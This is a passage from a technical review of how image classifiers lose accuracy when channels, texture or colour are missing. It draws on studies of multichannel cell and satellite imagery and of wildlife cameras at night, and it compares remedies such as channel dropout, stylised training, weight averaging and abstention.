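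Relative accuracy can be misleading. With one channel, MuCa-ViT is slightly more accurate than DiChaViT, yet it keeps 23% of its original accuracy while DiChaViT keeps 30%. MuCa-ViT's percentage is lower only because it was much more accurate with complete images.

When similar models all lose accuracy with few channels, the missing channels may not explain all of the loss, because the models can fail to use the same information in the channels that remain. One of Kim and colleagues' experiments suggests that this happened. Given only the three brightfield channels, MuCa-ViT was 23.5% accurate. When the researchers used its memory tokens to predict the five missing fluorescence channels and gave the classifier these predictions along with the real brightfield images, accuracy rose to 37.4%. The predictions came from the brightfield images alone, so those images must have contained information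 that the classifier had not used, and at least 13.9 points of the loss were avoidable.

Bao and colleagues separate the two kinds of loss more directly in one comparison. They trained networks on either all eight channels or the five fluorescence channels alone, using hierarchical sampling in each case, and tested both sets of networks on the fluorescence channels.

| Network | Trained and tested on eight | Trained on eight, tested on five | Trained and tested on five |
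|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vision transformer | 56.9% | 45.8% | 55.5% |
| ChannelViT | 68.1% | 57.6% | 56.8% |

The standard network and ChannelViT both lost about 11 points of accuracy without the brightfield channels. Training on fluorescence alone would have prevented most of the standard network's loss but none of ChannelViT's. ChannelViT lost accuracy because it had made good use of the brightfield channels and no longer had them.

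The brightfield channels appear to hold only about 1 point's worth of extra information based on the standard network's results alone, but 11 points' worth based on ChannelViT's. An estimate of information loss therefore depends on how well the networks being compared use the information.

### What improved the newer models

IC-ViT has the same architecture as ChannelViT, so its gain of 15 points with eight channels came from the initial training without labels. That training took just over 9 hours using one channel at a time, compared with almost 127 hours using all eight. Networks initially trained on one channel per image later reached 83.3% accuracy on validation images, compared with 78.1% for those initially trained on five. Lian and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, and their experiments do not establish the reason.

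ChanSFormer's 73.5% is hard to compare with the higher scores because it was trained only on labelled images, while IC-ViT and ChA-MAEViT also learned from unlabelled images or from reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues left both models out of their comparison. ChanSFormer's clearest advantage is speed. It processed images 55% faster than ChannelViT with 16-pixel patches and almost three times as fast with 8-pixel patches.

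Kim and colleagues designed MuCa-ViT to correct reliance on too few cues, which they argue is worse when channels overlap heavily. They measured how evenly ChA-MAEViT's summary token drew on the eight channels in JUMP-CP. It scored 1.6%, where 100% means that it drew on all eight equally and 0% means that it used only one.

MuCa-ViT's largest improvement over its predecessor was on the collection with the most similar channels, which fits the researchers' argument. However, they compared only three collections, which also differ in subject and in room for improvement. The 95.4% figure is from a single training run, and the average of three runs was about 95.1%.

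### Where a network merges its bands

Two networks can be equally accurate on complete images but depend on different bands. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks*, using about 14,700 satellite pictures of aircraft in five classes, such as fighters and large civil transports. Each picture had red, green, blue and near-infrared bands.

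The researchers built classifiers from ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, using either early or late merging. Early merging puts all four bands into one network as a four-channel image. Late merging puts the colour bands through one network and near infrared through another, then joins their outputs just before the final classification. They also trained networks on colour alone and on near infrared alone. All the accuracies were between 91.8% and 92.5%.

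To measure how much a network relied on near infrared, they gave each picture the near-infrared band of another randomly chosen picture and calculated

reliance = (original accuracy − accuracy after swapping) / original accuracy.

If accuracy fell from 92% to 46%, for example, the reliance would be 0.5. The researchers swapped the colour bands in the same way. Networks with early merging relied more on colour. Those with late merging relied slightly more on near infrared than on colour, and far more on near infrared than the early-merging networks did.

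Godfrey and colleagues suggest this is because colour makes up three of the four channels that enter an early-merging network. In a late-merging network, colour and near infrared start with equal shares, each supplying 512 numbers to the final layers.

That explanation did not hold for a second task, labelling every pixel of a satellite image as ground, foliage, building and so on. Both designs relied more on colour, and late merging strengthened this bias instead of reversing it. The researchers trained only one network of each design for this task, so the difference between the designs could be due to chance.

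The aircraft result is more reliable because it comes from five networks of each design. The networks trained on near infrared alone or colour alone were about as accurate as the others, so either set of bands is enough for this task, and almost any loss from removing the other would be avoidable. The swapping test doesn't measure that loss exactly, because it replaces a band with misleading values from another aircraft, which is closer to testing conflicting cues than to simulating a failed sensor.

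### Satellite maps with missing inputs

Ulku and colleagues tested what happens when a whole group of bands is missing. Their networks mark the pixels that belong to one kind of land cover, using three inputs per task. The crop task uses colour, near infrared and short-wave infrared. The tree task uses colour, a combined infrared-red-green image and a map of surface heights. The forest task uses radar, a multi-band image and terrain data.

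The score is intersection over union, the area marked in both the network's map and the correct map divided by the area marked in either. A perfect map scores 1. The table compares an earlier network called CBC with its successor, CBC-SLP, which stores information shared by all the inputs separately from information specific to each one. "Random removal" means that training sometimes left out entire inputs. The last column gives the higher of the two networks' scores when trained for that case alone.

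| Task and available inputs | CBC, complete inputs in training | CBC, random removal | CBC-SLP, random removal | Trained for this case alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, all inputs | 0.915 | 0.881 | 0.903 | – |
| Crops, short-wave infrared only | 0.473 | 0.856 | 0.865 | 0.824 |
| Trees, all inputs | 0.802 | 0.762 | 0.766 | – |
| Trees, height only | 0.499 | 0.584 | 0.576 | 0.591 |
| Forest, all inputs | 0.642 | 0.621 | 0.659 | – |
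| Forest, radar only | 0.369 | 0.497 | 0.569 | 0.560 |

The same kind of failure has different causes in different tasks. On the crop task, the score of the network trained on complete inputs fell by 0.44 when it was given only short-wave infrared. Another network scored 0.865 with the same input, so at least 0.39 of that drop was avoidable. With height alone, no network scored above 0.591 for trees. Most of that drop may be unavoidable, because a height map contains little information to distinguish a tree from a building of similar size.

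Training with random removal lowered CBC's scores by 0.02 to 0.04 when all inputs were present. Ulku and colleagues designed CBC-SLP to avoid this trade-off, and it did so for forest. But for crops and trees, the older network trained without removal still scored best with complete inputs. An operator whose sensors rarely fail might reasonably prefer that network.

Training a separate network for each case did not always give the best result. With only the colour input, the best separate network scored 0.661 for crops, while CBC-SLP trained on varying inputs scored 0.876. For trees, the best separate network scored 0.750 and CBC-SLP scored 0.691. A separately trained network therefore does not reliably show the best achievable performance, and estimates of information loss should use the best result from any method.

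The choice of test images can also change how much accuracy a model appears to lose. Bao and colleagues tested ChannelViT on So2Sat, a dataset of images classified into 17 climate zones. They removed all the Sentinel-2 bands and left only radar, as might happen under cloud. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 59.8% when they divided the images at random between training and testing, and from 63.0% to 47.4% when the test images came from different cities. Accuracy with all the bands was probably so high under the random division because neighbouring images from one city can end up in both the training and test sets. The test on different cities therefore gives a better estimate of how the model would perform in a new city.

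Results on the different-cities test again show that a different model design can reduce the accuracy lost when bands are missing. Two older models, TemplateMixingViT and ChAda-ViT, had similar accuracies with all 18 channels (55.9% and 57.0%), but with radar alone they scored 37.3% and 12.4%.

### A missing channel and a new kind of channel

All these tests remove channels that the network had in training. A laboratory that adopts a new dye, or a satellite operator who adds a new band, instead needs the network to use a channel that was absent from training. Channel dropout can train a network to work without a stain for mitochondria, but it can't train the network to interpret a stain that its training images never included. Laboratories and operators can test the loss of a channel by deleting it from stored images, but to test a new channel they need images that contain it.

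ChannelViT has particular difficulty with new channels because it learns a separate embedding for each channel it is trained on. ChanSFormer avoids this problem by starting every channel with the same summary token, which then changes according to the channel's content. A third design, BoC, processes each channel independently.

Zhang and colleagues compared the three by training them without labels on CHAMMI, which combines three collections of cell images with different channels. They then froze the networks and trained a simple classifier on the networks' outputs for labelled JUMP-CP images, which include channels absent from the earlier training. The table gives the accuracy with all eight JUMP-CP channels.

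| Images used in the first stage | ChannelViT | BoC | ChanSFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three collections | 23.9% | 39.4% | 40.8% |
| Without the Human Protein Atlas | 19.5% | 19.6% | 38.4% |
| Without the Allen cell images | 19.6% | 37.8% | 38.6% |

ChannelViT did little or no better than the probable minimum of 19.5%. Two likely causes are its missing embeddings, which the researchers replaced with zeros, and the fact that the first stage used only two channels at a time while the test used all eight. BoC worked in two cases and failed in the third, so its success with new channels seems to depend on which channels it was trained on. ChanSFormer was the most consistent on JUMP-CP, but BoC did better on CHAMMI's own test when the first stage left out the Allen images (46.8 to 44.4).

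The simple classifier behind ChanSFormer's results learned from labelled images that already contained the new channels, so even these results do not show that a network can interpret a new channel without labelled examples. A laboratory that changed its dyes but kept using its old classifier would lack those examples and could expect accuracy below these figures.

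## Trials of ways to make classifiers less dependent on one cue

Researchers have tried altering a classifier's training images, averaging its weights with another model's, letting it adjust to new images as they arrive, and adding a second sensor. The trials use different images and scoring methods, so a 10-point gain in one may mean more than a 20-point gain in another. Comparing them requires estimating how much accuracy each remedy could have regained.

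### The share of avoidable loss recovered

One common measure divides the accuracy that a remedy regains by the avoidable loss:

recovery = (accuracy with the remedy − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a model trained on the reduced input − accuracy before)

All three accuracies are for the reduced input, such as night pictures. In the fox survey, the classifier trained by day is right about 50% of night pictures, and one trained for night pictures is right about 80%. A remedy that reached 71% would have recovered

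(71 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 70%

of the avoidable loss. The fall from 95% to 80% does not enter the formula, because it is information loss.

Recovery can exceed 100% if the remedy beats the specially trained model, which means the avoidable loss was underestimated. It is also unstable when the avoidable loss is small. If only 2 points were avoidable, a chance difference of 1 point in the remedy's accuracy would change recovery by 50 percentage points. Recovery also leaves out any accuracy lost on ordinary images.

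Most trials do not include a model trained specifically on images that lack the cue, but Bao and colleagues' test of channel dropout on photographs reduced to their red channel did. On these photographs, the standard transformer's accuracy was 29.4% without channel dropout and 68.9% with it, compared with 70.0% for the specially trained model. Channel dropout therefore closed (68.9 − 29.4) / (70.0 − 29.4) = 97% of the gap.

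### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues tried to stop networks relying on texture by training them on images whose texture didn't indicate the class. They used style transfer to repaint every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from about 79,000. A dog might appear in the brushstrokes of a seascape, so the network would have to recognise it by its outline rather than its fur.

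An ordinary ResNet-50 had the right class among its top five answers for 92.9% of photographs but only 16.4% of the repainted versions. When the same design was trained on repainted pictures, it reached 79.0% on them. Roughly 63 points of the original drop were therefore avoidable, and the other 14 came from information lost in repainting.

The training raised the network's shape bias from 22% to 81%, but lowered its first-choice accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of picture gave an accuracy of 74.6%, and a final round on photographs alone raised this to 76.7%, slightly above the original network's accuracy.

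In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) later tested these networks alongside many other ResNet-50s. Their results include stylised pictures from 16 broad categories, which is enough to calculate recovery. The other columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Photographs | Stylised pictures | Recovery | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 76.2 | 37.1 | – | 24.1 |
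| Stylised pictures only | 60.2 | 90.9 | Comparison model | 30.1 |
| Both | 74.6 | 91.0 | 100% | 29.7 |
| Both, then photographs only | 76.7 | 45.0 | 15% | 26.9 |
| Textures swapped, labels follow shape | 76.2 | 64.5 | 51% | 27.9 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 57.5 | 38% | 32.6 |

Training on both kinds of picture recovered all the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on photographs by 1.6 points. Because the training used the same kind of picture as the test, the result shows only that one network can learn both tasks. The final round of training on photographs then undid most of the recovery. Someone who downloads a robust network and trains it further on their own daytime pictures could lose the robustness in the same way, without seeing any drop in accuracy on daytime pictures.

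DeepAugment and AugMix are better evidence about unanticipated changes, because neither uses paintings. DeepAugment distorts photographs by disturbing the workings of a network that redraws images, and AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of a photograph. Together they recovered 38% and did best on sketches. The recovery on sketches is unknown because no network in the comparison had trained on them.

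Stylised training also helped with some of the simulated damage in ImageNet-C. Training on both ordinary and stylised pictures lowered ResNet-50's average corruption error from 76.7% to 69.3%, with improvements for 13 of the 15 corruptions. Training only on stylised pictures gave a slightly worse average than training only on ordinary ones, at 77.3%, and raised the error on out-of-focus pictures from 74.7% to 88.8%. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges.

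### Whether shape explains the improvement

Geirhos and colleagues credited the better results on damaged pictures to the network's greater use of shape. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested that explanation by raising shape bias in another way. They used software to turn photographs into edge maps, which show white contours on black and contain no texture.

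One study compared versions of ResNet-18 trained on 20 ImageNet classes. Each network except the ordinary one trained first on one kind of altered picture, then on a mixture of those pictures and photographs. Every network classified about 87% of undamaged photographs correctly. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict pictures each network named by shape and how many by texture, along with its average accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions.

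| Altered pictures used in training | Named by shape | Named by texture | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Mummadi and colleagues found that training on edge maps raised the number of shape answers more than training on stylised photographs did, but accuracy on damaged pictures fell. Training on blended pictures gave the best accuracy, with far fewer shape answers. They concluded that stylising works because it varies the appearance of natural pictures so widely, and that the increase in shape bias is a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings.

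The comparison isn't perfectly even. In the second stage of training, the researchers weighted errors on edge maps only a hundredth as much as errors on photographs, because a larger weight reduced accuracy on photographs. They did not have to do this for stylised photographs.

The result also concerns damaged texture, and many of the corruptions leave plenty of texture in the image, unlike a camera that records none. In their September 2026 comparison, *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki found that learning from edges did help with sketches, which have outlines but little or no surface detail.

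### Greyscale copies, blurring and edges

If a classifier will be used with a camera that records no colour, the obvious remedy is to turn some of its training photographs grey. The classifier then has to find other cues for those photographs, and can still use colour for the rest. It can easily tell grey photographs from colour ones, so it need not lose much accuracy on the colour ones. Low-pass filtering some of the training photographs does the same for texture. The filter removes rapid changes in brightness from one pixel to the next and keeps gradual ones, which smooths away the texture of fur and fabric but leaves large shapes.

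*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a common test for methods meant to make classifiers less dependent on one cue. The dataset has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each ImageNet class. Its makers found fewer than 50 sketches for some classes, so they added flipped or rotated copies.

*Deep Models Under Domain Shift*, a 2025 paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested five networks on sketches, from AlexNet to a vision transformer. It reports that adding greyscale images to the training data and low-pass filtering both significantly improved robustness without lowering general performance. It also reports that adding artificial colour to the sketches worked better for the larger networks. The abstract gives no accuracies, so it can't be used to calculate how much lost accuracy each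 method recovered. Sketches also lack texture and shading as well as colour, so success on them does not show how well greyscale training prepares a network for camera images that lack only colour.

Kihara and colleagues tried a less direct method based on event cameras, which record only changes in brightness at each pixel and so pick up the edges of moving objects but not flat, still surfaces. They trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary photographs, partly to match the probabilities given by a "teacher" network trained on event recordings of the same pictures. They repeated this with a teacher trained on edge maps, and compared both methods with other kinds of training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the last column averaged over ten shifts of every colour in the picture.

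| Training | Photographs | Sketches | Colours shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 23.7 | 61.8 |
| Stylised pictures and photographs | 72.2 | 30.8 | 62.3 |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7 | 28.1 | 65.4 |
| Edge-map teacher | 71.1 | 27.9 | 66.1 |
| Random noise added | 74.4 | 25.4 | 62.6 |
| Adversarial attacks | 66.0 | 21.3 | 50.6 |

Training on stylised pictures helped most when texture was missing, and training with the two teachers helped most when colours were wrong. Training against adversarial attacks made both problems worse, so a network that resists one kind of change may be more vulnerable to another.

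The ordinary network's accuracy fell 11.5 points, from 73.9% on colour photographs to 62.4% on greyscale ones. The network with the event-camera teacher fell 5.1 points, from 69.7% to 64.6%. Most of the difference between these losses comes from the second network's lower accuracy in colour, which was 4.2 points below the ordinary network's, while its greyscale accuracy was just 2.2 points higher. If a network trained on greyscale could reach no more than 73.9%, using the teacher would recover at least 2.2 / 11.5 = 19% of the recoverable accuracy. An operator who expects a camera to lose colour only occasionally would do better with the ordinary network.

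### Averaging a visible-light detector with an infrared one

Training a detector further on infrared images improves it on similar images, but it can forget things it learned from a much larger collection of photographs. Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025), in *WiSE-OD*, tried to keep both kinds of knowledge by averaging the weights of the detector before and after its infrared training:

*θ* = (1 − *λ*) *θ*(visible) + *λ* *θ*(infrared)

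Here *θ* is the full list of weights and *λ*, usually 0.5, sets the balance between the two originals. The average is a single detector, so it runs as fast as either original, and it needs no further training.

Averaging the two detectors' weights might help by cancelling cues whose meaning differs between the sensors. For example, if the visible-light detector has a weight of −0.05 for a pedestrian's brightness relative to the pavement, and infrared training changes it to +0.05, the average is zero and the new detector ignores brightness. It keeps the weights for outlines that both detectors share. In a real network with many layers, the weights interact, so averaging them is not the same as averaging the detectors' outputs.

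The researchers built two test sets, LLVIP-C and FLIR-C, by applying 14 of the ImageNet-C corruptions to infrared pictures from surveillance cameras and cars. They used the strongest level of corruption for LLVIP-C and the second level for FLIR-C, whose original pictures were poorer. The results are for a detector called Faster R-CNN, scored by average precision out of 100. The score rises when the detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections. A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

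| Test pictures | Visible light only | All weights trained on infrared | Final layers trained on infrared | Average, *λ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLVIP, undamaged | 71.2 | 93.7 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| LLVIP-C, all corruptions | 41.0 | 56.4 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| LLVIP-C, contrast reduced | 47.5 | 0.0 | 51.5 | 10.6 |
| FLIR, undamaged | 65.5 | 77.6 | – | 82.2 |
| FLIR-C, all corruptions | 33.7 | 44.8 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

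On undamaged infrared images, averaging recovered (96.1 − 71.2) / (93.7 − 71.2) = 111% of the avoidable loss for LLVIP and 138% for FLIR. Averaging therefore did better than the infrared-trained detectors, which were not as good as the images allowed. The recovery on damaged images is unknown because there is no detector trained on damaged infrared for comparison. Averaging also improved two other detectors' results on both damaged sets.

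The failure on low-contrast pictures matters because thermal images often have little contrast already. Infrared training lowered the detector's score on these pictures from 47.5 to zero, and the equal average regained only 10.6 points. Setting *λ* to 0.2, closer to the visible-light detector, raised the score to 50.6 and left the average over all corruptions slightly higher than before, at 75.8. But that setting was worse for some other corruptions, and an operator would have to choose it without knowing which corruption would occur.

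Medeiros and colleagues acknowledge that damage added to images by software may not represent hardware noise or extreme weather. The simulated snow and fog were designed for photographs, whereas real snow would change the temperatures that a thermal camera records. The tests measure performance only on infrared images, so it is unclear how much performance the detector loses on ordinary photographs.

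### Adapting without labels

A new camera may come into use before anyone has labelled pictures from it. Test-time adaptation adjusts a classifier using only the unlabelled pictures it receives. In one version, called self-learning, the classifier labels the new pictures and then trains on those labels.

Self-learning works only if enough of the first labels are right. In the fox survey, the colour-based classifier labels every night picture "grey fox". Keeping only the labels with at least 90% confidence would not help, because those would all be "grey fox" too, and training on them would reinforce the mistake.

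The 2021 paper *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* tested self-learning, in which a network trains on labels it assigns itself, on ImageNet-D, which contains paintings, clip art, sketches and other styles covering 164 ImageNet classes. Error rates on two of the styles were very high from the start, and the researchers suspected that the self-assigned labels were too inaccurate to learn from. Calculating how much of the lost accuracy self-learning recovers would require networks trained with correct labels on each style.

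Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the responses of earlier layers, then multiply them by one adjustable number and add another. Mummadi and colleagues trained only these numbers on labelled examples of damaged pictures, leaving the pattern-detecting weights unchanged. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 77.3% on blurred pictures and from 61.3% to 82.7% on pictures with speckle noise. At least 34 percentage points of the loss from blur were therefore avoidable, and the network could already detect most of the patterns it needed. Because the training used labels, these results indicate how much accuracy adaptation might regain, but they don't show that it would do so without labels.

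### Adding a second sensor

A second sensor gives the classifier new cues, whereas the remedies so far make better use of the cues that remain. If the fox survey put a scale under the bait, and the animal's weight indicated the right species 90% of the time, independently of shape, the best achievable accuracy at night would rise from 80% to 90%.

The new cue can also become the one that the classifier depends on. Its log-odds weight is ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20, compared with 1.39 for shape, so it always decides the answer. If the scale jams at a low reading that suggests a grey fox, the classifier calls every animal a grey fox and its accuracy falls to 50%, which is 30 points worse than having no scale. If the scale is jammed for a fraction *f* of the time and nobody notices, the average accuracy is

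90(1 − *f*) + 50*f* = 90 − 40*f* per cent.

The scale is then worth having only if it is jammed less than a quarter of the time. If the scale reports its own faults and the classifier can work without it, accuracy never falls below 80%.

Training a network with inputs removed at random teaches it to cope when inputs are missing. Ulku and colleagues' work on satellite maps includes enough figures to calculate how well this works when only one input remains. For the earlier of their two networks, random removal recovered 109% of the avoidable loss for crops with only short-wave infrared, 92% for trees with only a height map and 67% for forest with only radar. It made the network slightly worse when all the inputs were present.

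These calculations assume that the sensors fail independently. Thick fog can hide a pedestrian from a visible-light camera and a short-wave infrared one at the same time, so two cameras may give less protection than calculated.

### The case against pushing models towards shape

Several of these remedies aim to make networks rely more on shape, as people do. To test whether that is a sensible goal, Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 networks with the ResNet-50 design that differed only in training, so differences in design could not explain the results.

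Networks with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary photographs. The most accurate network had a shape bias of only 17%. Among networks without adversarial training, those with a higher shape bias did somewhat better on sketches, artworks and stylised pictures, but not on damaged photographs. Adversarially trained networks instead did best on sketches and artworks when they used shape and texture about equally.

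Choosing a network by its shape bias can mean picking one that copes worse without familiar textures. One network trained against strong adversarial attacks had a shape bias of 72% but classified only 40.0% of the stylised pictures correctly, a recovery of 5%. The network trained with swapped textures had a shape bias of 28% and classified 64.5% correctly.

These are correlations, and Gavrikov and Keuper do not rule out that relying more on shape helps when combined with other changes. Still, gains on one test often fail to carry over to another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that networks more resistant to simulated damage or attacks did not generally do better on artworks and other renditions than their ordinary accuracy would predict. Kihara and colleagues reused their networks for 19 other tasks, retraining only the last layer.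 The network trained on stylised pictures did worse than the ordinary one on 12 of those tasks.

Shape may also be the wrong cue for some tasks. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that its value for recognising everyday objects may not extend to detecting melanoma, a skin cancer that doctors identify partly by colour. If the cameras in the fox survey never ran at night, relying on shape alone would reduce accuracy and bring no benefit.

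Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, suggest first checking whether shape is the main cue in a collection of images. They smooth away each image's fine detail and measure how similar the result is to the original. A drawing hardly changes, so shape probably matters most, while a photograph of gravel changes a lot. For collections dominated by shape, they adjust the classifier's max-pooling layers, which keep the strongest response in each neighbourhood, to compare points further apart. They then retrain only the final layer. This consistently improved accuracy on such collections, especially with few training images.

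### When the information is gone

A classifier's answer depends only on the picture it receives, regardless of how it was trained. If two foxes of different species produce identical night pictures, the classifier must give both the same answer and be wrong about at least one. Neither better training nor recolouring the picture can raise accuracy above the limit set by the lost information.

The classifier can, however, decline to answer. Suppose half the night pictures show a fox from the side, where shape gives the right species 95% of the time, and half show it from the front, where shape gives the right species 65% of the time. A classifier that answers for every picture is 80% accurate. One that answers only for the side views is 95% accurate on those, and leaves the other half of the pictures for a person to examine or to be recorded in the survey as "fox, species unknown". Abstaining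 keeps doubtful answers from being recorded as reliable, but it does not identify any more foxes.

Letting a classifier abstain when its confidence is low works only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. The classifier that follows colour is 98.7% confident about half of the original night pictures and 82.6% confident about the rest. If it answered only when it was more than 90% confident, it would be right on 80% of the pictures it answered, up from 50%, but every answer would still be "grey fox" and the survey would never record a red one. Operators therefore need to check how often a classifier abstains, and how often it is right, for each class separately.

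A second picture can settle some doubtful cases. If shape gives the right answer 80% of the time and the errors in the two pictures are independent, the pictures will agree 68% of the time, and when they agree, the answer will be right 94% of the time. If the animal has unusual proportions, the errors will not be independent, because another night picture would lead to the same mistake. Using a white flash would add the missing colour, but it might frighten the fox away.

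## Accuracy of wildlife cameras, face matching and car sensors after dark

Wildlife cameras, security cameras and the cameras behind car windscreens have to work day and night. In some comparisons of day and night accuracy, they do no worse after dark. Where accuracy does drop, the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop comes from missing colour, because darkness also changes many other things.

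### Wildlife cameras that score higher at night

After dark, a typical wildlife camera switches from colour to greyscale and lights the scene with a near-infrared flash. A white flash would preserve the colour but could scare animals away and distort population estimates, according to *The Potential of Diffusion-Based Near-Infrared Image Colorization*.

In *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection*, Moallem, Pathirage and colleagues (2020) trained two CNNs to decide only whether a picture contained an animal. The pictures came from cameras aimed at artificial watering holes in Texas. One CNN trained on 1,846 daytime pictures and the other on 736 night pictures. The daytime CNN was 94% accurate and the night CNN was 98% accurate, although the night pictures had no colour and there were fewer than half as many of them.

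Moallem and colleagues point out that the infrared flash washes out much of the background, so empty night scenes look alike, whereas daytime scenes vary with the weather and the shadows. That made the night classifier easier to train, but it may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. Both classifiers mistook about 4% of empty scenes for animals, but the daytime classifier missed animals in 52 of 398 pictures and the night classifier in only 1 of 150. Birds may be part of the reason, because they are small and made up most of the daytime animals, and few came at night.

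The result shows that missing colour need not make a classifier less accurate if it was trained to work without it, at least when the task is to find animals rather than to tell species apart. It doesn't show that darkness makes any particular animal easier to find.

The researchers also trained a single classifier on day and night pictures together, which was 91% accurate, compared with 96% for the separate day and night classifiers. The 96% appears to be a plain average of the two classifiers' scores, 94% and 98%. Four fifths of the test pictures were from daytime, and counting every picture equally gives the pair about 94%, so their advantage may be closer to 3 points than 5.

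*ShadowWolf* (2025) also reports better results at night. In pictures from enclosures at German wildlife parks, its detector found 51% of the wolves by day and 73% at night. But the camera's infrared lamp reaches only 15 metres, so wolves farther away did not appear in the night pictures and did not count as missed. In the daytime pictures, labellers could pick out distant wolves, and the detector missed many of them. A survey of how many wolves passed the camera would miss the distant ones at night, and the detector's score does not reflect this.

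### Location, season and light

A wildlife classifier must also work in new places and different seasons, and three studies give some idea of how much these matter compared with light.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured the effect of location using pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on other pictures from those locations and from nine new ones. They split the pictures from the training locations by alternate days so that the training and test sets covered the same seasons.

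In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a species classifier at the same location over time. They updated the classifier, BioCLIP 2, with a camera's past pictures and tested it on pictures from the next period, usually about a month. For comparison, they trained another version on pictures from every period.

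In *SatoyamaCT*, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of light, using pictures from three regions of Japan. They trained a classifier on daytime colour pictures and measured how many sika deer it recognised in night infrared pictures, then did the reverse. Because they tested only one species, changes in the mix of species could not affect the result.

| Difference between training and test pictures | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
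|---|---|---|
| New location (Beery and colleagues) | 91.9% | 80.4% |
| Later period, same camera (Jeon and colleagues) | 90.4% | 82.2% |
| Trained by day, tested at night, sika deer (Inoshita and colleagues) | Not reported | 63% |
| Trained at night, tested by day, sika deer (Inoshita and colleagues) | Not reported | 75% |

On pictures cropped closely around the animal, the classifier's error rate rose from 8.1% at familiar locations to 19.6% at new ones. On uncropped pictures it rose by about the same proportion, from 19.1% to 41.0%, so an unfamiliar background is probably not the only cause. Beery and colleagues estimated that the classifier needed 20 times as many examples of a species to do as well at new locations as at familiar ones.

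Moallem and colleagues found an extreme case of dependence on background. Classifiers trained on other wildlife collections reported an animal in nearly every empty picture from Texas. When the researchers used software to erase the watering fountain from these pictures, the classifiers began to label them correctly.

The figures for later periods are averages over 20 cameras, with every species counted equally. The 8-point difference probably overstates the effect of time, because the comparison version also had more training pictures. The difference also depended on how the model was trained. Simply retraining BioCLIP 2 on everything a camera had recorded so far lowered its average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%, partly because a camera may record very few pictures of its rarer species. Jeon and colleagues reached 82.2% by adjusting only a few of the model's weights and correcting for how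 common each species was.

Neither study reports day and night results separately, so some of the difference attributed to place or time could come from a change in the share of night pictures.

The deer experiment tests the effect of light directly, but it lacks a necessary control, the accuracy of a night-trained classifier on night pictures. The daytime classifier recognised 63% of the deer at night, so its avoidable loss would be 32 percentage points if a night-trained classifier recognised 95% of them, but only 7 points if it recognised 70%.

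A classifier trained on night pictures can't depend on coat colour, and most of the cues it does use are still there by day. This would explain why moving from night to day was easier. However, night pictures make up 76% of the collection, so the night classifier may have had more examples to learn from.

Some of the loss of accuracy at night may be unavoidable. When two experts independently labelled the same 1,000 pictures, their agreement was 0.645 on infrared pictures and 0.720 on the others, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Many disagreements were over whether an animal was identifiable.

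Results for the same collection varied widely between regions. Inoshita and colleagues trained four models on two regions at a time and tested them on the third. All four did worst in Wakayama, scoring 16 to 27 points below their average for the other two regions. One model labelled some hares, wild boar and raccoon dogs there as sika deer with 97% to 99% confidence.

That model was still more accurate when its confidence was higher. Its accuracy rose from 59.3% to 81.5% when it answered only for the half of the Wakayama pictures with the highest confidence scores. But a standard correction for overconfidence, which improved calibration in the other regions, made it worse in Wakayama, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 8.8 to 14.7 percentage points.

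### Day and night results by species

Tan, Chao and colleagues (2022), in *Animal Detection and Classification from Camera Trap Images*, compared how accurately detectors recognised individual species by day and by night. They used 25,657 pictures of 17 species from a national park in north-east China, and trained detectors on day pictures, night pictures or both. They tested the day detectors on day pictures, the night detectors on night pictures, and the joint detectors on both kinds. The table gives average precision out of 100.

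| Detector | Trained by day | Trained at night | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 98.4 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 97.3 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| FCOS with ResNet-101 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 97.8 |
| FCOS with ResNet-50 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 97.9 |

For every detector in the table, joint training beat the average of the two separately trained models, the opposite of the result in Texas. Tan and colleagues had expected separate training to work better. The projects differed in task, number of pictures and type of network, so it is unclear which difference caused the disagreement, and a new project would need to try both methods.

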